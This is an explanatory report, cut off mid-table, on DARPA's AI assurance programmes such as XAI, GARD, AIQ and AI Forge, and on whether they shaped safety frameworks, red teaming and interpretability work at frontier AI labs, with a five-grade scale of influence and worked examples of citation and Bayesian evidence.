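# DARPA's AI assurance programmes and their influence on safety practice at civilian frontier labs

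## DARPA's AI programmes and the safety practice of frontier labs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a US Department of Defense agency that pays outside teams to do high-risk research for the military. Since 2012 it has funded a series of programmes on assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required. The first dealt with ordinary software, and most later ones deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same period a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, came to develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier labs have their own procedures for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but they share much of their vocabulary with DARPA, including "robustness", "interpretability", "alignment" and "control". This suggests a shared history, but whether there is one is hard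 to establish because DARPA gives many of its results away and its people move on to other jobs after a few years.

### How DARPA works

DARPA was founded in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and its mission is still to prevent such surprises. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes the "DARPA model" as combining a flat organisation with a tolerance of failure. DARPA has supported AI research since the early 1960s. At a CSIS event, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, estimated that about 70 per cent of the agency's programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. DARPA's offices have since changed, and Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*, listed six, including an Information Processing Techniques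 Office now responsible for AI and cyber research.

Each programme begins with a programme manager, who sets the challenges and milestones and oversees the teams. Managers come from industry, universities or government. They typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. In the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a former manager put the maximum at six years and the agency's annual budget at about $3.5 billion.

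According to *Our Research*, an archived DARPA page, the agency's programmes last three to five years on average, and about 100 managers run roughly 250 of them at any given time. When a programme ends, DARPA moves the money elsewhere and the staff usually leave. The agency warns readers of its archive that there may be nobody to answer questions about old work. Former managers and researchers can carry ideas into companies without leaving much of a written record, so a thin record at DARPA is only weak evidence that its programmes had no influence.

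DARPA finds research teams by publishing solicitations. The solicitation for Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a programme on mathematical guarantees for generative AI, followed the usual sequence. DARPA posted it on 4 June 2024, met prospective bidders on 14 June, and set deadlines of 25 June for abstracts and 13 August for full proposals (DARPA, 2024). Bidders for a later programme on attacking battlefield AI had just under eight weeks, from 12 March to 6 May (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2025). The winning universities, companies and institutes, which DARPA calls performers, work under contracts or similar agreements. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the software company Kitware, an AIQ performer, reported an award of $3.7 million for evaluation work.

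The work proceeds in phases, with what the book *The DARPA Model* calls "well-defined metrics to measure success". AIQ has two 18-month phases, the first on specific problems and the second on combinations of model classes and architectures, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance and accuracy*. Plans can change between phases. When DARPA (2023) chose the teams for In the Moment, a programme on AI in difficult decisions, it planned a first phase on medical triage in small military units and a second on mass-casualty events. By January 2026, Kitware, which works on the programme, was describing a second phase on cybersecurity (*Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, 2026).

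The last step is transition, which means handing results to a user such as a military service, a company or an open-source project. Turek gave the example of GARD, a programme on defending machine learning against deliberate deception. Its teams wrote new defensive algorithms, some with researchers at Google, and released tools as open source. DARPA also supplied tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek added that the commercial route is sometimes the most efficient way to get a technology into the military, because a company then has its own reasons to maintain it. Commercial uptake is therefore one of the outcomes DARPA hopes for, which makes some influence on frontier labs plausible even before considering the evidence.

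DARPA has no power to tell those labs what to do, however. It pays for research and does not write safety rules for companies. Several neighbouring bodies are easy to confuse with it:

- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does comparable work for the intelligence agencies.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon's AI office. It helps the whole department adopt tools that already exist, whereas DARPA works much earlier in the research pipeline.
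- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian body that tests frontier models. It sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and DARPA names it as a close collaborator on AI Forge, its newest programme in this area.

### The programmes

Thirteen programmes are relevant to the question, but most had little to do with the kind of model that frontier labs build. DARPA's *HACMS* concerned the embedded software in vehicles, medical devices and phones. DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy with driverless vehicles and drones in mind. The test problems in DARPA's *XAI* were classifying events in multimedia data and choosing actions in simulated missions. GARD dealt mainly with classifiers that an attacker can fool by altering the input, a danger that DARPA (2019) described as a concern for commercial as well as military users.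 ARCOS, which DARPA (2019) launched a few months later, concerned the certification of military software in general.

DARPA's programmes took up language models late, and some do not cover them. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) focuses on generative AI, and the AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build automated bug-finders with the help of commercial models. SABER began after both but excludes language models. In response to a prospective bidder's question about them, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the focus is on "discriminative AI", meaning systems that classify or detect. DARPA's *CLARA* starts from the criticism that industry gets only weak assurance by adding automated reasoning to a large language model. AI Forge is the only programme whose stated purpose is to bring frontier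 companies, universities and government together on shared research problems.

DARPA's programme pages state each programme's aim but seldom give a start or end date, so several entries in the table rely on announcements or performers' accounts. HACMS is over, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a page by one of the HACMS research teams, and its solicitation date comes from CPS-VO's *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). The dates for XAI come from XAITK, the site of the toolkit that grew out of the programme. Vanderbilt ISIS's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* refers to ARCOS in the past tense. The entry "probably over" for Assured Autonomy and GARD is an inference from their age. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme, and DARPA (2024) announced its contracts in December 2024,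 which would mean it ends at about the present. CLARA's planned start date comes from DARPA's (2026) amendment to the solicitation.

| Programme | Aim | Dates | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) | Build embedded software with machine-checkable proofs of correctness and security | Solicitation February 2012 | Over |
| XAI (Explainable AI) | Make machine-learning systems that can explain their decisions to users | 2017 to 2021 | Over |
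| Assured Autonomy | Keep checking the safety of machines that go on learning in use | Announcement August 2017 | Probably over; no end date found |
| GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) | Defend machine learning against broad classes of attack | Bidders' meeting February 2019 | Probably over; no end date found |
| ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software) | Automate the assessment of evidence that software is acceptably safe | Announcement May 2019 | Over |
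| ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) | Combine learning with symbolic reasoning to make systems more trustworthy | Call June 2022; teams September 2023 | Unclear |
| In the Moment | Test whether people delegate more readily to AI aligned with human decision-makers | Announcement March 2022; teams June 2023 | Second phase under way in January 2026 |
| AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) | Find mathematical guarantees of what generative AI can and cannot do | Call June 2024 | Under way in December 2025 |
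| ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) | Measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a system is for it | Contracts December 2024 | Due to end about now |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Find and patch flaws in open-source software automatically | Two-year contest; final results August 2025 | Contest over; transition work continued |
| SABER | Build a red team (a friendly team of attackers) for battlefield AI | Solicitation March 2025 | Presumably under way |
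| CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) | Integrate machine learning tightly with logical proof | Solicitation February 2026 | Planned start 22 June 2026 |
| AI Forge | Fund university research on interpretability, control and robustness with frontier companies | Workshop January 2026 | First-cycle challenges public in August 2026 |

### What frontier labs do for safety

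A lab's safety practice centres on its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. The first framework appeared in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

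The procedure starts from threat models, which are plausible ways a model could lead to catastrophe. The most common are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. The company sets a capability threshold for each. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's thresholds also cover misalignment, the risk that comes from a model's own aims.

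The company then tests the model against the thresholds, typically before release and often also during training and after release. A careless test can understate a model's abilities, so seven of the twelve policies say the company intends to draw them out fully. If the model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards. OpenAI's policy is to hold back a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to require safeguards even during development for a model at the "Critical" level. METR found that eleven policies include measures to protect model weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

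Labs use other safety practices alongside the framework. In alignment training, developers use examples and feedback to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Red teams inside and outside the company then try to make the model misbehave despite that training. Once the model is in use, filters block some dangerous requests and answers, and the lab monitors for misuse and unexpected model behaviour. The lab publishes a system card with a major release, which reports the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose.

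The capability threshold seems to have no close counterpart among the DARPA programmes in the table. DARPA has mostly asked whether a system will do its job reliably, including under attack, whereas a threshold concerns a model that works well and could help someone cause a disaster. The labs' work is more like DARPA's in red teaming, interpretability, the robustness of safeguards, and the use of evidence to argue that a system is safe. Any influence DARPA had on the labs is more likely to be found in those areas.

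### The question

The modest claim that DARPA research helped the field is fairly easy to support. DARPA's *GARD* lists Google Research among the contributors to the programme's public tools, which DARPA (2021) released to encourage better defences. Anyone working on adversarial attacks could use the tools.

"DARPA's methods shaped lab safety procedures" is a much stronger claim. Supporting it requires identifying a particular procedure at a particular lab, such as a test or a safeguard, and tracing it to work that DARPA funded. In its strongest form, the claim also implies that the lab would otherwise have done something different, which is hard to show because separate groups often arrive at similar techniques. Evidence can also support a conclusion between the two claims, and a five-grade scale from mere contact to dependence distinguishes these intermediate cases.

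The question is whether research that DARPA has funded since 2012 changed any of the safety procedures described above at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a comparable lab, and if so, how much. The labs may also have influenced DARPA, so a link between DARPA and a lab does not by itself show who learned from whom. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits to teams in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Marge told a conference in August 2026 that eight frontier companies took part in the workshop that drew up AI Forge's research agenda.

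Whether DARPA's programmes influenced safety practice at frontier labs matters first for research funding. AI Forge is based on the hypothesis that shared early-stage research can speed the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and Marge argued that the market alone will not produce AI that is verifiably trustworthy under attack. Evidence that earlier programmes had changed what labs do would strengthen the case for spending public money on such research. If the labs built their procedures without DARPA, the case for its assurance programmes would depend mainly on their value to the military, and a funder who wanted safer commercial models might do better to pay for research closer to the labs.

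Shared vocabulary is poor evidence of military influence over civilian AI, whether the claim comes from critics who object to that influence or from officials who want credit for it. DARPA's *In the Moment* programme, for example, uses "alignment" to mean fitting an AI system to the way particular people make decisions in fields such as medicine, where experts disagree. DARPA contrasts this with alignment research on chat systems, where it says the main goal is to avoid "noxious behavior".

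## What counts as influence, and which records show it

Research policy has no standard measure of influence. Even commercialisation, a simpler outcome, has no single accepted definition, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), which assesses the Pentagon's research funding for small businesses. The five grades of influence, from contact to dependence, therefore need their own definitions.

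### The five grades

| Grade | What it requires | Clear case |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Lab staff met people doing DARPA's research, or demonstrably knew of it | Lab staff help to write a DARPA research agenda at a workshop |
| Common funding | DARPA and the lab both paid the same people for related research, together or in turn | A university group studies attacks on classifiers under a DARPA contract, then continues with a grant from the lab |
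| Reuse of a result | The lab used a particular method, dataset, program or finding that DARPA paid for | Lab researchers run a DARPA-funded attack program against their own model |
| Adoption in a safety procedure | The result became part of how the lab decides whether, or with what safeguards, to release a model | A system card gives a DARPA-funded test among the grounds for release |
| Dependence | Without DARPA's work, the procedure would have been different | Internal records show that staff needed a test, found only the DARPA-funded one and built a release rule around it |

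Contact and common funding are opportunities for influence, while the other three grades are effects. A lab can reuse a public tool from a DARPA programme without either, since anyone can download it. The grades also apply to ideas that pass from a lab to DARPA.

Attending the same conference as DARPA's researchers does not count as contact, because the big machine-learning conferences bring together much of the field. A joint session would count. Money counts as common funding only if it supports related work. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a paper critical of military money in AI research, co-author Gururaja acknowledges military funding that supports part of his work but "was not specifically associated with this project". Such money would not count, even if it came from DARPA.

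Reuse is hardest to judge when a lab paper lists a DARPA-funded study among related work. The reference shows that the lab knew of the study, so the grade is contact. If the lab's experiment copies the study's method, the grade is reuse, even if the paper doesn't cite the study.

If a lab runs a DARPA-funded test on one model, reports the result in the system card and drops the test for the next model, that counts as adoption for the first model only, because the test figured in that model's release decision. Dependence can also apply to only some releases. Suppose the lab would have invented the same test by itself a year later. If it released models during that year, the case counts as dependence for those releases, because the lab would have checked them differently without DARPA. If it released none, DARPA's work only saved the lab some effort, and the grade stays at adoption.

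### What each record can show

Most attempts to trace research funding start with the acknowledgements in papers, which often give a contract number. The number ties a paper to an award, which is good evidence that DARPA funded the work but doesn't show that anyone used the result. The number also may not identify DARPA, because the agency often has another military office issue its contracts. The patent newsletter FedInvent, in *DOD 2025 Analysis*, found 308 DARPA-funded patents without DARPA contract numbers.

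Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences for funding statements and found none in 53 per cent of the machine-learning papers. They treat their funding counts as a lower bound. Their data leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and they note that OpenAI publishes mostly through its own channels. A search of conference papers would therefore miss much of what frontier labs write.

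Databases of acknowledgements add their own errors. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues, 2016) compares two databases with a hand reading of the acknowledgements in 7,510 British cancer papers. The better database, Web of Science, found about 93 per cent of the papers with a funder but listed the funders incorrectly in about 32 per cent of cases. The comparison is from another field, but it suggests checking the paper itself before concluding that DARPA did or did not fund it. This report discusses acknowledgements in AI papers alongside the programmes on explanation and robustness.

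A citation shows that an author knew of a work, but often not that the work influenced them. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 researchers how much references had influenced the choices in their own papers. The researchers rated 17,154 references on a five-point scale and judged 54 per cent to have had only minor or very minor influence. Highly cited papers were more likely to have had a major influence, but the estimated chance was still only about 21 per cent for a paper with 10,000 citations. A lab's citation of a well-known DARPA-funded paper is therefore weak evidence of reuse unless the lab explains in the surrounding text what it took from the paper.

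Asking the citing authors is probably the best available check, but their answers may be wrong too. *Measuring academic influence* (2015), which defines an influential reference as one that the citing authors call influential, notes that they may feel obliged to credit a respected paper, forget what they absorbed from another, or play down a rival's work.

Software provides firmer evidence of influence. A public program's package list shows which outside code it uses, and its change history usually shows when a developer added each package. These records can establish reuse even when the accompanying paper does not cite the code. They do not cover a lab's private code, where most release testing presumably happens, or cases where engineers read about a method and wrote their own version.

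Career moves show that someone had the chance to carry knowledge from one place to another. The most detailed evidence on DARPA concerns movement into the agency. In the preliminary paper *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) matched programme managers' career histories to the agency's payments from 2012 to 2019. They called a recipient "connected" if the project's manager had worked or studied there. For example, Kitware became connected in 2018, when it received money for a project run by Matt Turek, who had worked there until 2017. Connected recipients got more money on average, and within three years had more patents and more citations to those patents. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to managers' inside knowledge of what an organisation can do, and found little sign of favouritism. If they are right, people carry useful knowledge into DARPA,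 but influence on the labs would mostly require people to move out of the agency.

Joint programmes usually leave a public list of participants and sometimes a record of who contributed what. These records show that the two sides had contact, and that they shared funding if both paid the same researchers, but seldom show which ideas passed between them. Procurement records give the recipient, amount and date of a payment. Their industry codes are too coarse to identify AI safety research, and Ebrahimi and colleagues could find a code for only 4,478 of their 8,139 entries. A contract under which DARPA buys access to a lab's model would show that DARPA is a customer, but not that it influenced the lab's research.

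Only a lab's own policy texts and system cards are likely to show adoption directly, because they describe the lab's procedures, but they are hard to search systematically. *Dark citations to Federal resources* uses the term "dark citations" for references to guidelines, manuals and web pages that the usual indexes do not track. Safety frameworks and system cards have much the same form, so citation counts will mostly miss what they cite, and finding it requires reading them. The later discussion of the frameworks' origins draws on that reading.

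### Studies of research spillover

Economists have traced public research into industry mainly through patents, which must cite earlier work. In *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (2019), Fleming, Greene and colleagues examined US patents by US inventors since 1926. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged government support, or if it directly cited a patent or paper that did. The share of patents relying on federal research peaked at 30.0 per cent in 2011 and was 28.2 per cent in 2017. The Defense Department supported 6.2 per cent of US inventions in 2017, more than any other department.

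These figures depend heavily on the definition. Patents from research that the government funded directly made up only about 2 per cent of US patents issued between 1981 and 2020, according to CSET's *Summary of Bayh-Dole Patent Trends*. The two studies cover different periods and groups of inventors, but much of the gap probably arises because Fleming and colleagues count a single citation as reliance. Many of their cases would be graded as contact on the five-grade scale. They also state that they have no estimate of what companies would have patented without the federal research, so their results cannot establish dependence.

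*Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages* (Whitehair and Johnson, 2026) counts the patents that cite papers from 2010 to 2015 acknowledging DARPA or one of three other military funders. DARPA's papers received 6,847 patent citations, the most of the four both in total and per paper. Companies with defence contracts accounted for 27.0 per cent of those citations. IBM, Intel and Google were prominent among the companies citing the four agencies' research.

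DARPA-funded science reaches companies outside the defence industry, including one that now runs a frontier lab. But Whitehair and Johnson treat citations of this research as evidence of diffusion, not of cause. Their papers also predate nearly all of DARPA's AI assurance programmes, and the counts cover every subject DARPA funds, not just AI.

For AI in particular, Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI*, analysed 114,670 US patents granted between 1976 and 2019. Of these, 3,597 acknowledged government money, and 46 per cent of that group named the Defense Department. Instead of counting citations, Iori and colleagues measured each patent's place in the whole chain of later inventions. For a patent *p*, they computed

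*w*(*p*) = *w*⁻(*p*) × *w*⁺(*p*)

where *w*⁻ is the number of citation paths that reach *p* from the oldest patents in the network, and *w*⁺ is the number that lead from *p* to the newest. A patent with three paths in and four paths out lies on twelve complete paths. The measure can pick up work that a simple count would miss. Two patents from the 1980s, by Bell Laboratories and IBM, laid the foundations for modern speech recognition but drew fewer than 200 citations in thirty years.

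Government-backed patents scored 224 per cent higher on this measure than the others, or 196 per cent higher after an adjustment for patents owned by US universities. The effect was strongest early in the technology's development and weakened as private investment grew. The general result held when Iori and colleagues used statistical methods meant to correct for the possibility that agencies had picked promising fields. On this evidence, public money, much of it military, helped steer AI as a whole. If the same pattern holds for safety research, DARPA was most likely to influence the labs through its earlier programmes, before the companies spent heavily on the subject themselves.

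A comparison group gives some idea of what would have happened otherwise. *The Impact of Federal R&D Contracts on Firms' R&D Productivity* (Knott, Josephson and Lee, 2025) compared companies that had taken federal research contracts with purely commercial ones. The contracts made companies' research more productive, and the gain grew with the length of the relationship but not with the amount of money. No similar comparison is possible for frontier safety practice, because only about a dozen labs have published a framework and all of them work in the same research field.

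Patents are also limited evidence about safety practice. Labs are unlikely to patent a rule for deciding whether to release a model, and Fleming and colleagues note that their method does not cover trade secrets. The spillover studies make influence on the labs more plausible in general, but a claim that DARPA influenced a particular procedure needs its own evidence.

### What can distort the evidence

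**Mixed funding.** Several sponsors often pay for the same research, and each can count the whole result as its own. In Iori and colleagues' data, the six most frequent funders' shares of government-backed AI patents add up to 114 per cent, so some patents must name more than one funder. If DARPA paid for a tenth of a project whose method a lab later reused, the grade is still reuse, but the case for dependence is weak because the other sponsors might have covered DARPA's share.

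DARPA's teams and the labs recruit from the same university departments and read the same literature, so both can pick up an older academic idea independently. The labs may then appear to have learned it from DARPA, particularly if DARPA published first.

Two groups can invent similar techniques independently. Dates can rule out the later group's influence on the earlier one, but cannot prove the reverse. Better evidence of influence comes from shared details that nobody had a reason to choose, such as an odd parameter value, an unusual name or a repeated mistake.

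DARPA places security controls on some technical data, as Whitehair and Johnson point out, and labs keep many of their safety methods private to protect their business or to avoid helping attackers. The strongest links could therefore be among the hardest to see. This secrecy is a reason to be cautious about concluding that DARPA's programmes had no influence, but it isn't evidence that they did.

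Public agencies have to justify their budgets, which gives them a reason to describe their influence generously. For example, the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of university computer science, credits itself with funding more than 6,900 doctoral dissertations in AI and quantum science between 2000 and 2022 and with propelling the careers of leaders in those fields. The number may well be right, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have done the same work with other funding. DARPA's statements about its own successes need the same caution. Companies have a reason to understate outside influence when acknowledging it could give others a claim on their work.

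US law requires inventors to declare federal support in their patents, so it is possible to measure how often they fail to. Kwon (2024), in *Underappreciated government research support in patents*, analysed about 84,000 pairs of a patent and a paper on the same research. Where the research had federal support, 28 per cent of the patents did not acknowledge it. Omission was more common where private interests had more at stake in using the results. IPWatchdog's *Claims That Scientists are Underreporting Federal Support on Patents* (2024) disputes the method on the grounds that patent applications and academic papers differ. A paper may well include federally funded experiments that the patented invention did not need, so 28 per cent could be too high.

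*The Government Patent Register* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) lists many government-funded patents whose text doesn't mention the funding. *Late disclosures of federal funding in US patents* identifies more than 3,000 patents whose owners acknowledged federal support only in a later correction.

DARPA itself has had to work out after the fact what its money produced, even though it held the contracts. In 2020 the campaign group KEI examined 126 patents and 154 applications by the vaccine company Moderna, which had received DARPA money since 2013, and asked the agency to investigate missing disclosures of that funding. KEI's *DARPA announces investigation into Moderna's failures to disclose mRNA vaccine patents* (2020) quotes a DARPA spokesman who said the agency was checking which patents, "if any at all", came from its awards. Moderna replied that it had disclosed the support in at least one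 patent, apparently an international application outside KEI's survey.

### Two test cases

Suppose DARPA pays for a student's doctorate on attacks against image classifiers, and five years later the former student works at a frontier lab and writes its policy on red teaming. The case counts as common funding because DARPA and the lab have both paid the same person for related work. The grade rises to reuse if the former student draws on a particular method from the thesis, and to adoption if the policy requires that method. It stays at common funding if the policy contains only general advice about testing, which the former student could have learned anywhere.

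A CV cannot show that the lab's policy depended on DARPA's money. Without that money, the student might have done the same doctorate on a civilian grant, or the lab might have hired someone else who would have written much the same policy. DARPA may still deserve credit for training a capable person, but that is a contribution to the workforce, which it would have made even if the lab had never used anything from the thesis.

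Suppose a DARPA team and a lab each use the same textbook's method for listing the ways a machine can fail. The DARPA team publishes its version in 2019, and the lab publishes a nearly identical one in 2023. Neither knew of the other. This case gets no grade, even though the similarity and the order of the dates both suggest influence.

Small changes to the story would alter the grade. If the lab's engineers had found the textbook through the DARPA team's paper, they would have known of DARPA's work, and the grade would be contact. If they had copied an improvement that the DARPA team made to the method, the grade would be at least reuse. And if DARPA had paid for the research behind the textbook's method, the lab would be reusing a DARPA result without knowing it. Because the grade depends on where the method came from and who paid for it, it can be zero even when the two procedures look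 the same. It can also be high when nobody at the lab has heard of the programme.

### How much silence proves

If a lab's safety documents never mention DARPA, influence is less probable. How much less depends on how likely the lab would be to mention DARPA if the influence were real. The following numbers are made up to illustrate this.

Suppose that, before reading the documents, an investigator puts the probability that DARPA influenced a certain procedure at 0.3. If the influence was real, the chance that the documents mention it is 0.6. If there was none, the chance of a mention is 0.02, which allows for courtesy references and mistakes. The chance of silence is therefore 0.4 with influence and 0.98 without it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of influence after finding no mention is

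(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 0.12 / 0.806 ≈ 0.15

Silence has halved the probability. The result changes a good deal if labs rarely cite their sources:

| Chance of a mention if influence was real | Probability of influence after silence | Probability of influence after a mention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

At a mention rate of 0.1, silence barely changes the investigator's estimate. Kwon's result offers a rough comparison. If 28 per cent of inventors omit federal support that the law requires them to declare, the mention rate is 0.72, and silence would lower the probability from 0.3 to 0.11. Labs have no such duty when they write a safety policy, so their rate is probably lower. An investigator could estimate it by taking procedures whose outside origin is already known and counting how often the lab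 names the source in its documents. Silence about DARPA is stronger evidence against influence if the lab carefully credits other outside research in the same document than if it credits nobody.

A second document without a mention lowers the probability of influence further, from 0.15 to about 0.07, but only if the two documents are independent. If the same staff wrote both and seldom cite anyone, the second adds very little evidence. Raising the rate of false mentions from 0.02 to 0.1 cuts the probability of influence after a mention from 0.93 to 0.72, but barely changes the probability when there is no mention. The higher rate may be more realistic for ordinary citations, since many of the references in the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues had little influence on the work that cited them.

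## Explainable AI and interpretability research in the labs

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) and the labs' interpretability teams both try to explain what a neural network does, but for different people. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. David Gunning, who managed the programme, also wrote the 2017 slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which list the questions a user should be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?"

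Interpretability researchers at frontier labs look for the mechanisms inside a model, usually to answer other researchers' questions. An accurate description of a mechanism may not help users at all, and they may learn when to trust a system without knowing how it works. Gunning and Aha point out that early AI systems could list every step of their reasoning and still left users without the understanding they needed.

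### A heat map and an internal feature

Suppose an image classifier labels a photo "bicycle". A heat map colours the parts of the photo that contributed most to that answer. One common method takes the grids of activity in a late layer of the network, works out how strongly the bicycle score responds to each grid, and adds the grids together, weighted by those responses. The resulting map might highlight the wheels, which shows a user that the network relied on the bicycle and not on the garage behind it. But the map doesn't show what the network detected there, because it would look much the same for wheels, spokes or round objects in general.

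An identified internal feature supplies that missing part. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) describes unit 246 in an object classifier, a unit (roughly an artificial neuron) that responds to bicycle wheels. The claim applies to every photo, not just this one, and a researcher can test it by switching the unit off and checking whether the bicycle score falls.

DARPA's XAI programme funded a team, led by the contractor Raytheon BBN and including MIT researchers, that used both heat maps and explanations based on neurons. The team matched neurons to concepts so that its system could explain that an object "is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The programme therefore differed from lab interpretability more in purpose than in technique.

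### What XAI did

DARPA conceived XAI in 2015 and started it in May 2017, with a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30. Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. Of the eleven teams, five worked only on the data problem, in which an analyst must decide which of a system's findings to report, three worked only on autonomous systems, and three worked on both.

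Gunning and Aha describe a tension between performance and explainability. Deep neural networks are often the most accurate systems and the hardest to explain, while decision trees are the reverse. DARPA backed three ways around this:

- Deep explanation alters a neural network, or adds to it, so that it learns features people can understand.
- Interpretable models have a more structured form from the start, such as a list of rules.
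- Model induction treats any model as a black box and infers a simpler approximation from its inputs and outputs.

The teams' methods varied widely. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts inside a pedestrian detector, measured the effect on its output, and used the results to give the user a causal explanation. Texas A&M paired deep networks with simpler models that imitated them. Rutgers explained a decision by choosing the training examples that would best teach a person what the model had learned.

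In IHMC's model, an explanation changes the user's mental model, meaning their idea of how the system works. A better mental model should improve the user's performance with the system and lead to appropriate trust, which includes distrust when the system is likely to be wrong. IHMC proposed separate measures for satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust. Separate measures are useful because an explanation could score well on satisfaction while persuading an analyst to accept wrong answers.

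The evaluation plan had four conditions. Users worked with the system when it gave full explanations, partial explanations or none, and with a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and comparing it with the other system can show whether making it explainable reduced its accuracy.

By the end of the programme, DARPA counted about 12,700 participants in its user studies, about 1,900 of them supervised. The programme's managers concluded that users prefer systems that explain their decisions. This is a modest result by IHMC's own standards, because people can like an explanation that does not help them. Researchers at Berkeley found that letting users advise a self-driving car through written rules improved safety and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone. Researchers at Oregon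 State University compared four combinations of heat maps and explanations of the rewards an AI agent expected. Some combinations had strengths, but none was clearly the best.

These studies are the most distinctive thing XAI produced, but they have no obvious place in a frontier safety framework, which does not cover how well users work with a model's explanations.

### Network Dissection and its funding

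The MIT research on neurons is a better candidate for a link. Network Dissection, the method in the 2017 paper, puts a number on claims such as "this unit detects wheels". Bau and colleagues assembled a large collection of images in which most concepts had labels for individual pixels, and tested each unit against 1,197 concepts. For each unit *k*, they found the level of activity that it exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared those regions with the ones labelled as concept *c*:

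IoU(*k*, *c*) = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

with both areas summed over the images. If a unit's regions cover 300 pixels, the wheels cover 500 and the overlap is 200, the score is 200/600, or about 0.33. A unit counted as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. The bar is low, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same at other thresholds.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing human raters the units that people could interpret in the last such layer of one network. The raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. Another experiment tested a claim from an earlier paper, co-written by Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, that random mixtures of units are as meaningful as single ones. The MIT group mixed a layer's 256 units by a random rotation, which loses no information and so need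 not affect accuracy. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, which suggests that single units are more meaningful than random mixtures.

Bau's group then moved from labelling units to changing them in *GAN Dissection* (2018), which concerns networks that generate images. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 of a layer's 512 units that seemed to cause visual flaws. Switching them off reduced the images' distance from real ones, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images in 72.4 per cent of comparisons. Switching off other sets of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms, but the tables and chairs remained.

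According to the papers' acknowledgements, XAI paid for part of this research, but not for the first paper. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended version of that paper, acknowledges DARPA's support, as do *GAN Dissection* and *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), a further study of image generators.

| Paper | DARPA support | Some other supporters |
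|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, April 2017 | None acknowledged | National Science Foundation (NSF), Office of Naval Research, Google, Amazon |
| *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, November 2017 | XAI, FA8750-18-C-0004 | NSF, Office of Naval Research, Google, Amazon |
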